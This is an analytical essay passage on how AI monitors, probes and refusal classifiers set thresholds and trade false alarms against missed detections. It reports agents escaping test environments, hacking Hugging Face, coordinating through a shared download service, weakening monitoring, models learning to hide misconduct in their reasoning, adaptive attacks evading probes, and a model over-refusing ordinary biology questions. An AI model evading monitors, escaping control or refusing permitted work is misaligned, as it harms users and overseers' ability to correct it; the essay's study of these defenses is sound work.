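The AgentDojo results depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one case. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts counts as a chance for a false alarm and also as a chance for a detection. Of the 82 cases in the test, 31 were mixed. This grouping might suit a service that retries each task many times, but an ordinary user usually runs an agent once. The grouping also doesn't represent a system that stops at the first alarm, which would never make the remaining attempts.

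Gao recalculated the results for fewer attempts, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% limit, the text-based comparator caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten. At the 10% limit with a single attempt, its detection rate ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which of the ten attempts was used. At the 5% limit, only four of the ten attempts had enough safe calibration cases to set a threshold.

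The 38 unsafe cases also fell short of the 40 that Gao had required before running the test. Gao did not add cases afterwards, which protects the result from selective reporting but leaves it imprecise. The AgentDojo figures are therefore good evidence that a probe can rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm, but a poor estimate of how many attacks a probe would catch in ordinary use.

### Too few cases, overlapping scores and poor transport

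The four settings fell short for different reasons, and more data would help with only some of them.

ST-WebAgentBench's calibration data included only 23 independent safe task templates, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. Gao's rule therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Although the test runs contained 2,237 moments at which the monitor could check the agent, they covered only 28 independent templates with a safe run. More data can fix this shortage if it comes from new tasks.

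In LASR, the main difficulty is overlapping scores. Gao had 372 safe calibration cases, but some requests the model would answer scored as high as many it would refuse. With more calibration data, the developer could set the threshold more precisely, but the scores would still overlap. When Gao dropped the safety margin for a small calibration set, the activation probe's detection rate at the 5% limit rose only from 72% to 75%. Moving more of the available data into calibration didn't solve the problem either. The developer needs a better signal, which might come from more training data, a different layer or a larger model.

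Overlap explains less of the shortfall in Models Under Pressure, where Gao had only 69 safe calibration cases. For the 5% limit, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score among them, which turned out to be far stricter than necessary. Gao's lower threshold for the 10% limit detected 74% of the high-stakes requests with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, still below 5%. A developer with several hundred calibration cases could probably have justified that lower threshold under the 5% limit.

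On AgentDojo, a 10% limit on false alarms set in calibration did not hold in the test. There were enough calibration cases for this limit, and the calculation put the main probe's false-alarm rate at no more than 8.9%, with 95% confidence. In the test, the probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor and the text-based comparator each reached 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising at least 14 false alarms.

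Gao did not establish what had changed, but the user tasks in the test were new. Alarms were also unevenly spread across applications. At the 5% limit, every correct alarm came from tasks in Slack. The text-based comparator raised false alarms on 14% of the safe Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of safe cases overall. A change in the mix of applications could therefore push a monitor over its limit.

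Jailbreak detectors have the same weakness. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then tested the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. It raised false alarms on 12% to 27% of the users' prompts, depending on which of four models it monitored. Chance variation in a set of 200 prompts could explain a few percentage points of the increase, but not all of it.

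*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports even more trouble with a text-similarity guardrail for agents. The guardrail's thresholds flagged none of the 192 acceptable calibration replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. If those replies had been independent and typical of later ones, one could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1.6%. On new task templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 acceptable replies from Luna (8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (36%).

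Calibration cases from actual use can correct such an error until the traffic changes again, but more cases from the old source cannot. When Tehabsim and colleagues fixed this transport problem by recalibrating on prompts from real users, they gained better control over false alarms. But with the new thresholds, the detectors mostly missed some types of jailbreak, in some cases despite a high AUROC. The old, looser thresholds had hidden this overlap problem.

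### Warnings during longer agent runs

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested failure warnings on four much larger collections of agent runs. The runs came from 17 agent programs and 39 language models. The collections were WebArena (web browsing), τ²-Bench (customer conversations that involve tools), SkillsBench (coding) and TerminalBench (command-line work).

PrefixGuard reads an agent's log instead of its activations. For each benchmark, a language model writes a small program that sorts every log entry into fixed fields, such as the action, the tool's result and its status. A small neural network then reads these fields one step at a time and updates a risk score. The monitor does not need to run a large language model while in use.

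Huang and colleagues, like Gao, calibrated on the highest score from each successful run, but their 10% limit holds only on average. They trained one version of the monitor to predict failure within the next three steps and another to predict whether the run would fail at all. In the table, the share of the run left is an average over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Caught, next three steps | Run left | Caught, any later failure | Run left |
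|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

These alarms were far more useful than those on AgentDojo. Their actual false-alarm rates were between 7% and 12%. The version trained to predict any later failure often raised its alarm before the run was half over. On τ²-Bench and TerminalBench it caught fewer failures than the three-step version, so an operator has to choose between more warning time and fewer misses.

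Ranking quality was again a poor guide to how well a monitor worked as an alarm. Huang and colleagues measured it with AUPRC, which averages precision over the range of detection rates. For the three-step target, AUPRC was highest on WebArena, at 0.84, and lowest on TerminalBench, at 0.56. But the WebArena monitor caught the fewest failures and gave the least warning, while the TerminalBench monitor gave the most warning. One reason is that AUPRC rises with the base rate, which here is the share of steps that fall close to a failure. WebArena runs are short, so their share is 30%, compared with 7% on TerminalBench.

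On τ²-Bench, the false-alarm rate exceeded 10% every time Huang and colleagues trained the monitor and reached about 13% for one target. This looks like another transport failure, but the evidence is weaker than on AgentDojo. With 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points. The repeated trainings all used the same runs, so they aren't independent confirmation.

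The experiment was also an easy test of whether a monitor works in new settings, because every task in the test data had appeared in the training data. A monitor could learn which tasks usually end in failure and raise an alarm when it recognised one. The SkillsBench results suggest this may have happened. In an earlier version of the study, Huang and colleagues classified about 71% of that benchmark's failures as visible only when a final checker examines the work. If those runs had looked like successful ones, the monitor would have flagged them no more often than it flagged successes. It could then have caught at most about 36% of all failures, but it caught 74%. Either the runs contained more clues than the classification implies, or the monitor had learned which tasks or agents tend to fail. If it had learned that, it would be much less able to warn of failures on a new task.

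Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the neural network with a small state machine, which is easier to inspect. It had 8 to 64 states, each with its own risk. But 25 of the 48 versions raised no alarm on any test run. Too many successful runs had reached the riskiest state, so any threshold low enough to flag that state would have broken the 10% limit. Unlike in ST-WebAgentBench, the monitors raised no alarms because their scores were too coarse, and more calibration runs would not have fixed this.

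How an operator could use PrefixGuard's alarms depends on how often the agent fails. About two thirds of the TerminalBench runs failed. Stopping every test run flagged by the version trained to predict any later failure would have cut short about 2,040 of the 2,318 failing runs, along with 122 of the 1,122 successful ones. That could be worthwhile if a failed run only wastes computing. But if an agent fails once in 100 runs, the same policy with the same error rates would stop about 108 successful runs for every nine failing ones. A second check of each flagged run might still be worthwhile, but stopping them all would not.

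Huang and colleagues did not test any intervention, and intervening on an accurate warning may not help. Gao cites work by Vasudev and colleagues in which a model predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but letting it intervene could make the agents succeed less often.

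## Classifiers that block responses in live services

None of the monitors that Gao audited could keep false alarms to 5% of safe cases and still catch 80% of the unwanted ones. Even a 5% rate would be far too high for a public chatbot, because at 10 million requests a day it would wrongly refuse about 500,000. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built filters for live services and published their error rates and costs.

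### Anthropic's first version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what to block and what to allow. The chemical-weapons rules, for instance, block advice on obtaining restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry. A language model wrote training examples to fit the rules, and Anthropic trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the response after every token and can stop it midway.

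An early prototype classifier covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to succeed until Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which made it unusable in a real service.

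For the next version, Sharma and colleagues added many more examples of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested this version, which covered only chemical weapons, on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the training data. The model refused more than 95% of them with the classifiers, compared with 14% without. The classifiers therefore stopped about 94% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

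To measure false alarms, Sharma and colleagues ran the filter on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. At 10 million requests a day, the same rate would produce 38,000 extra refusals daily. Because this estimate rests on only 19 conversations, chance variation means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21,000 to 55,000.

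### A cheap probe in front of a costly classifier

Anthropic's next system had to block less and cost less. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the response together with the request. It was harder to evade but needed 50% more computing. They then put a cheaper monitor in front of it, which reads all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the costly classifier. The computing cost per request is

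$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{cheap}} + e \, c_{\text{costly}}$$

where $e$ is the share of traffic that the cheap monitor escalates. In one design, the cheap monitor was itself a language model, about a third as expensive as the costly classifier, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the costly classifier costs 1 unit per request, the total is 0.33 + 0.1, or 0.43 units. The cheap monitor accounts for 77% of that, so the obvious saving is to make it cheaper still. The final system uses an activation probe, which costs almost nothing, and the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic.

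Out of 10 million requests, the probe escalates 550,000, and the whole system refuses about 5,000. More than 99% of the requests the probe escalates are therefore still answered, perhaps after a short delay. If the probe blocked responses by itself at the same threshold, the service would refuse all 550,000.

Adding a stage can also increase misses, because the service blocks only exchanges that the probe has escalated. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the classifier flags 95% of those, the system catches 93%. Developers therefore set a low threshold for escalation. The final system also combines the two scores for each escalated exchange, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. This kind of combination missed fewer attacks than either monitor alone on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. The probe and the classifier made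 less similar mistakes than two classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's errors.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems on live traffic and on attacks by paid testers. The last column shows the number of attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Queries refused | Refusals per 10 million | Serious jailbreaks found |
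|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, separate classifiers for request and response | 100 | 0.073% | 7,300 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 3,800 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 28 | 0.036% | 3,600 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5,000 | 1 in 198,000 |

The 0.050% comes from a shadow run in December 2025, in which the final system scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, an apparent drop of almost nine tenths, but the two figures come from different traffic, rules and ways of counting. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the previous system in the table, but were higher than with either of the two intermediate designs. In effect, Anthropic accepted about 1,400 more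 refusals per 10 million requests to cut computation by a further factor of eight. Anthropic says the whole filter now adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

These percentages include correct refusals, so at most 5,000 refusals could be wrong. Real attempts to build weapons are presumably rare enough that most of the 5,000 would be false alarms.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. If its true rate of serious jailbreaks had been the same as the previous system's, testers making 198,000 attempts would still have found no more than one about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds. The number of jailbreaks per attempt depends on how skilled and persistent the testers are, so it isn't a detection rate. The closest figure to a detection rate is for a probe alone, with a threshold that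 refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Successful attacks got past it in about 1.4% of the 7,000 exchanges. Some of the other attacks would have failed even without the probe, so its missed-detection rate must be higher than 1.4%.

### Why the probe waits for visible harm

The training labels say only whether an exchange as a whole is harmful. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for that paragraph towards 50%, which could cause many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

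$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, positive for harmful text and negative for harmless text. A position with a score of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange hardly counts, so the probe is free to score it as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. Averaging over 16 tokens also stops a single odd word from triggering a refusal.

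This training reduces false alarms but makes early warnings less likely. Anthropic's probe learned to raise an alarm only once harm appears in the text, so its alarms on responses mostly detect harm that is already there. StreamGuard, by contrast, learned to forecast where a response was heading.

### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues built their Gemini probes to detect requests for help with hacking, which are harder to separate from legitimate work because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. Their two-stage design accepts requests that score below a lower threshold, blocks those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this one can block a request by itself.

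Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A two-stage system could be more accurate than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score instead solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely, because any one of the 900,000 tokens could trigger one. The team selected a probe that averages scores within windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to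 the tokens it has learned to treat as important, and then takes the highest average.

| Monitor | Long prompts: missed | Long prompts: false alarms | Many turns: missed | Many turns: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 8% |
| Highest scores, 20 sets of weights | 0% | 82% | 21% | 10% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% |

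The selected probe handled long prompts well without any long training examples. Training a probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. Conversations with many turns remained difficult for every monitor. The harmful purpose in the test conversations became clear only gradually, so each ten-token window could look harmless on its own. The training data also contained only 41 attacks of this kind. The false-alarm rates for these conversations are rough, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61 harmless conversations.

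Adaptive attacks were even harder to detect. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten to avoid detection, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but they report error rates from test sets, not refusal rates from the live service.

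### Setting the threshold from weighted errors

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave each kind of error a weight: 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. They took the threshold with the lowest weighted average of the error rates on validation data. Those data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so in practice they minimised

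$$50 f + 5 m$$

where $f$ is the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and $m$ is the missed-detection rate. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of only 1. The test results for the selected design show how much this choice matters:

| Weight on missed attacks | False alarms on ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | $50f + 5m$ | $50f + m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 78 | 44 |
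| 1 | 0.2% | 16.7% | 94 | 27 |

Each threshold has a lower total than the other under its own weights. The team raised the weight because the earlier version missed too many attacks, including 70% of the rewritten ones.

The weights apply to error rates, and harmless requests are far more common than attacks, so the tenfold weight on false alarms does not make one false alarm ten times worse than one missed attack. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the final weights imply that missing one attack is about as bad as refusing 1,000 harmless requests, up from 200 under the earlier weights. At that base rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would receive 1,000 attacks. The probe alone would stop about 910 of them and refuse about 70,000 harmless requests. Under the team's weights, the benefit outweighs the harm, but few companies would want to refuse that many harmless requests,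 which is a strong reason to send uncertain cases to a second monitor.

### Who bears the false alarms

Legitimate researchers receive a disproportionately large share of these refusals. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a professional chemist or biologist and that all of the false alarms fall on this group. Anthropic's 5,000 refusals per 10 million requests would then block half of the group's 10,000 requests. The papers offer some evidence of this imbalance. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the comparison classifiers did. The Gemini formula explicitly allows the same imbalance, since its weight of 2 makes a false alarm on a security question count one twenty-fifth as much as one on ordinary traffic.

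The objection became much louder in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* collected users' bug reports and a complaint by the immunologist Derya Unutmaz that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Anthropic said it had knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and the filter let it offer the model to everyone else. The 0.05% figure measured on Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't be applied to Fable 5.

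Anthropic deals with false alarms mainly by making each one less disruptive. According to its help pages, the company's next most capable model can answer most requests that are blocked on Fable 5. This helps a student with a homework question more than a scientist who is paying for the strongest model. When users asked for help developing advanced language models, Anthropic at first hid its intervention. After researchers protested, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, though it warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. Visibility also matters for accuracy, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

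Under Elkan's rule, the risk of a catastrophe can justify blocking even when almost all alarms are false. Suppose that 200,000 of 10 million requests concern biology and ten of these are dangerous. If the service blocks all 200,000, only one refusal in 20,000 is correct. If a weaker answer costs each harmless user one dollar, blocking is still worthwhile when a dangerous answer would do more than about 20,000 dollars of damage on average. The expected damage from helping with a biological weapon could easily exceed that, even if the help only slightly raised the chance of an attack. A rude joke that does two dollars of damage would justify a refusal only if at least a third of the alarms were correct. For a researcher who loses a week of work, however, a refusal costs far more than one dollar, and the damage needed to justify it rises in proportion.

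The severity of a harm doesn't by itself justify a low threshold, because a broad filter refuses more people. When Sharma and colleagues extended their improved method from chemical weapons to all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, or 174,000 of 10 million requests. A service with separate filters for 20 topics, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, could refuse up to 7.6% of harmless requests. A narrow filter for a severe harm can have a low threshold because few harmless requests come near it. Fable 5's biology filter targeted a severe harm but covered all of biology, which is why so many of its false alarms affected ordinary users.

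Developers can narrow the category of content a classifier blocks instead of raising its threshold. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes how Anthropic did this for a later model, Claude Opus 5. The model's two-stage hacking filter lets users search for flaws in source code, which programmers do to protect their own software, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where it is more useful to attackers. Anthropic can also lift some blocks for security professionals it has vetted. This spares the people most likely to trigger false alarms, but anyone who gets through the vetting dishonestly also avoids those blocks.

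## Alarms that call a human during training and internal use

A filter on a public chatbot acts automatically, so each false alarm denies a user an answer. When a developer monitors its own models during training, testing and internal work, the alarm can go to an employee, who reads the record and decides whether to stop anything. A false alarm then wastes the employee's time. OpenAI described one such system in March 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and a much larger one on 29 October 2026, after it.

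### From coding agents to training runs

In the March system mentioned in the first section, a language model read the sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents. A member of OpenAI's staff gave more detail in *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time, and it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The more severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Agents had tried to upload files to the public internet and to get around restrictions, but the monitor had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

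Some readers doubted that a model would report misbehaviour by a copy of itself. The staff member shared this concern but said that several monitors, including older models, checked each session. But models from one company may miss the same kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) presents the October system, which has four automatic stages before a person gets involved. The details here come from NDTV Profit and Diario TI:

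| Stage | What it examines | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Whether a session needs a closer look |
| Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Whether to open an investigation |
| Investigating agent | The agent's whole history, with the option of running code to check evidence | What happened and how serious it is |
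| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The conversation compared with network logs and past incidents | Whether to alert a person |

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The later stages can find failures that no single conversation reveals. In The Indian Express article *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, said that current monitors tend to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. An agent that tries a second route after the first is blocked may look merely diligent, but if hundreds of agents do this against the same server, the network logs show an attack.

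### Why employee reports are a weak test

In March, OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees had independently reported, as well as others they hadn't. One LessWrong reader called the employee reports "a pretty low bar".

Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions and employees notice 50 of them, mostly blatant cases such as a deleted folder. If the monitor catches all 50 and half of the other 950, it detects 100% of the reported cases but only 52.5% of all cases. The reported cases would give a fair estimate of the overall detection rate if employees noticed a random selection of failures, but failures that are obvious to a person are probably also easier for a language model to detect. Having few reports also makes the estimate imprecise. Even with a random selection, catching 20 out of 20 would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 86%.

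The same reader asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against behaviour designed to evade it. The staff member answered that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor should detect the planning because models' written reasoning was easy to monitor and seemed to be beyond their control. The staff member also said that testing with deliberate attacks was a high priority. This argument has weakened since March. By October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI held that its advanced models, including Astra, had gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

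Training can make that problem worse. If a model receives a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct and continue it. OpenAI has observed this effect. NDTV Profit reports that the company therefore keeps training samples that a monitor flags and leaves their rewards unchanged. An alarm can justify an investigation or a pause, but punishing the model for it could make later alarms less reliable.

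A monitor also can't catch failures in sessions it never reads. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested the older system in July and August and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If a monitor catches 90% of the failures it reads but reads only 90% of sessions, it catches about 81% overall. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that agents themselves have sometimes weakened monitoring, in one case after misinterpreting a user's instruction.

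### Estimating missed failures from a random sample

The random 5% of unflagged traffic that OpenAI sends to the reviewer model makes it possible to estimate how many failures the probes miss.

Suppose that the later stages find three real failures in one week's sample. Each failure that the probes missed had a 1 in 20 chance of landing in the sample, so the best estimate is

$$\text{failures missed by the probes} \approx \frac{3}{0.05} = 60$$

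The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three failures. If the probes had missed 12 failures, the sample would contain 0.6 on average, and three or more in only about one week in 40. If they had missed 175, it would contain almost nine on average, and three or fewer about as rarely. The 95% range is therefore roughly 12 to 175.

If the probes had correctly flagged 240 failures in the same week, they would have missed an estimated 60 out of 300, or 20%, with a range of about 5% to 42%. Sampling for more weeks narrows the range. If four weeks of samples contained 12 failures, the estimate would still be 60 missed failures a week, but its range would shrink to roughly 31 to 105.

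Even when a sample contains no failures, dozens may have been missed. The developer can rule out 59 or more missed failures with 95% confidence, but not 58, by the same calculation that set a minimum of 59 safe tasks for a 5% limit. The sample would also miss a single disastrous session 19 times out of 20.

These estimates assume that the reviewer recognises every failure it reads. If it recognises only half, three discoveries imply about 120 missed failures instead of 60. The later stages must also reject the reviewer's false alarms, because each one they accept would add 20 nonexistent failures to the estimate.

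The range also assumes that the failures are independent. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. A 5% sample of their sessions would have contained about 35, so sampling would almost certainly have exposed the attack to a reviewer that could recognise it. But counting those 35 sessions as separate failures would have led to an estimate of 700 missed failures, when there was one incident. The developer therefore has to choose the alarm unit, such as a session or an incident, before counting.

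OpenAI's sample doesn't measure what the reviewer model misses in Codex traffic or in the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs, because both skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. OpenAI has described these as some of its highest-risk work. To measure those misses, the company could draw another random sample from the sessions that the reviewer cleared and give it to the investigating agent or to people. OpenAI does audit its current internal traffic, but its October post gives no numerical detection rates, according to Diario TI.

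### What user reactions can add

A reviewer model may overlook a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) presents a method for finding such cases after release. Reasoning models examine users' responses to a chatbot for signs that something has gone wrong, then diagnose the fault.

Counting complaints would be simpler than having a model read them, but the count can miss a small fault. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a day and normally receives 200 complaints. A new fault affects 50 conversations, and 15 of those users complain. The total rises to 215, but chance alone would push it that high on about 15% of ordinary days, so an alarm set at that level would go off falsely about once a week. A model that reads the complaints might notice that 15 people describe the same new problem, which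 would be much stronger evidence of a fault than the total.

User complaints reveal only failures that users can see and dislike. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison is unlikely to complain about the answer. A user may also be pleased with false praise or fail to spot an invented reference. During training there may be no user, so the developer has to rely on the agent's activity and on records from the systems it interacts with.

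A complaint about a chatbot can justify immediately reading similar conversations, since a false alarm wastes only the reader's time. Changing the model on the same evidence would be harder to defend, because people complain about correct refusals and unwelcome facts as well as real faults.

### Lead time and response time

An alarm prevents harm only if people can act before the harm arrives:

$$\text{lead time} > t_{\text{deliver}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{contain}}$$

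The delay in responding to an alarm includes the time to get it to a responder, the time the responder needs to understand it, and the time to stop the agent. High-priority alerts at OpenAI typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit.

Checking at intervals delays the alarm. The reviewer model checks Codex sessions and advanced training runs at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. With a check every 30 minutes, a failure that begins at a random moment goes unchecked for 15 minutes on average.

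In the September incident, a model in a live training run reached the internet through a configuration error, and a person began to review the alarm within 18 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. That delay is short enough to interrupt an intrusion that develops over several hours, but far too long to stop a command that deletes a database in seconds. It also doesn't include the time needed to understand and contain the problem.

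In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, responders would have had more than 30 hours between the alarm and the breach, enough time to finish even a slow investigation. However, OpenAI improved the monitors after learning of the attack, and catching one known incident doesn't establish how often they would catch others. The replay also gives little information about false alarms, because a monitor that raised an alarm every half hour, whatever the agents did, would have produced the same lead time. A stronger test would run the monitors on the attack and on many ordinary evaluations, with the thresholds fixed beforehand, and publish the rates of missed attacks and false alarms.

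Diario TI reports that the monitors for misbehaviour were not active on the original evaluations. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and advanced training runs, and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models in the evaluations also had reduced safeguards. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that safeguards in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the main weakness was coverage, and a more accurate monitor would not have helped unless it was active on these evaluations.

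OpenAI had other warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool alerted the company on 27 June, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents also used a shared software-download service as a message board, so heavily that it had an outage. Security staff investigated and locked the service down but did not yet understand the full scale of the activity, ITPro reports.

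The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* places the attempt to escape around 9 July and the break-in between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face first discussed it around 20 July. OpenAI said this account contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week late, and that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

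The June alert came two weeks before the breach, much earlier than the alarm in the replay, but it did not prevent anything. In the inequality above, $t_{\text{understand}}$ was longer than the lead time. The 30 hours in the replay would have been enough only if the people who received the alarm had recognised its importance. The later stages of the October system should help with this because they give responders a reconstruction of events instead of a single suspicious log entry, but the replay did not test how people would have reacted to the reconstruction.

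### How many false alarms people will answer

OpenAI can't run its alerts around the clock for all work because there are too many false alarms. According to Diario TI, only alarms from the most advanced training runs can wake a responder at any hour. Alerts about other traffic run only during office hours, and alerts about internal Codex traffic are switched off.

Responding only during office hours can use up even a long lead time. The Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation, so by this description it would be covered only during office hours. If agents escaped from an evaluation and the alarm went off at six on a Friday evening, 30 hours before they broke into another company, the break-in would happen at midnight at the end of Saturday. The responder would see the alarm at nine on Monday morning, 33 hours too late. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, which would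 avoid this delay if the escape triggered one of them.

The number of alarms that people can investigate properly sets a much higher minimum precision than the cost of a single false alarm does. If a needless call at night costs 500 dollars and an unprevented break-in costs a million, Elkan's cost rule makes a call worthwhile whenever the probability of a break-in is above 0.05%. But at that precision, responders would get about 2,000 calls for each real incident, which is more than anyone could answer.

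To see how high, suppose that a company monitors 100,000 sessions a day, ten of which contain a serious failure. Its automatic stages pass eight of the ten to responders, who can investigate 40 alarms a day. At most 32 of those alarms can be false, or one for every 3,100 or so acceptable sessions, and precision has to be at least 20%. In general,

$$\text{minimum precision} = \frac{\text{real failures flagged per day}}{\text{alarms that people can investigate per day}}$$

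Lowering the alarm threshold to catch more failures can leave the company worse off. Suppose a lower threshold flags nine of the ten failures but raises 400 alarms a day. If responders pick 40 of these at random, they will find 0.9 real failures on average instead of eight. Ranking the alarms by severity would help them find more, if the ranking is good.

As with Anthropic's two-stage filter, each added stage can lose real failures. If three stages each pass on 90% of the real failures they receive, only 73% reach a person. A stronger reviewer can reduce this loss. OpenAI found that monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than monitors based on the sister models Terra and Luna, although Diario TI notes that OpenAI had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind.

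Missed failures can be expensive enough to justify a large budget for investigating alarms. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI was later reviewing old data to find where its agents had gained unauthorised access, reportedly spending more than 500,000 dollars a day, and had informed over 100 organisations about possible incidents. If each alarm cost 100 dollars to investigate, that money would pay for 5,000 investigations a day. A company with more staff could accept lower precision, but each person would still struggle to stay alert after hundreds of false alarms.

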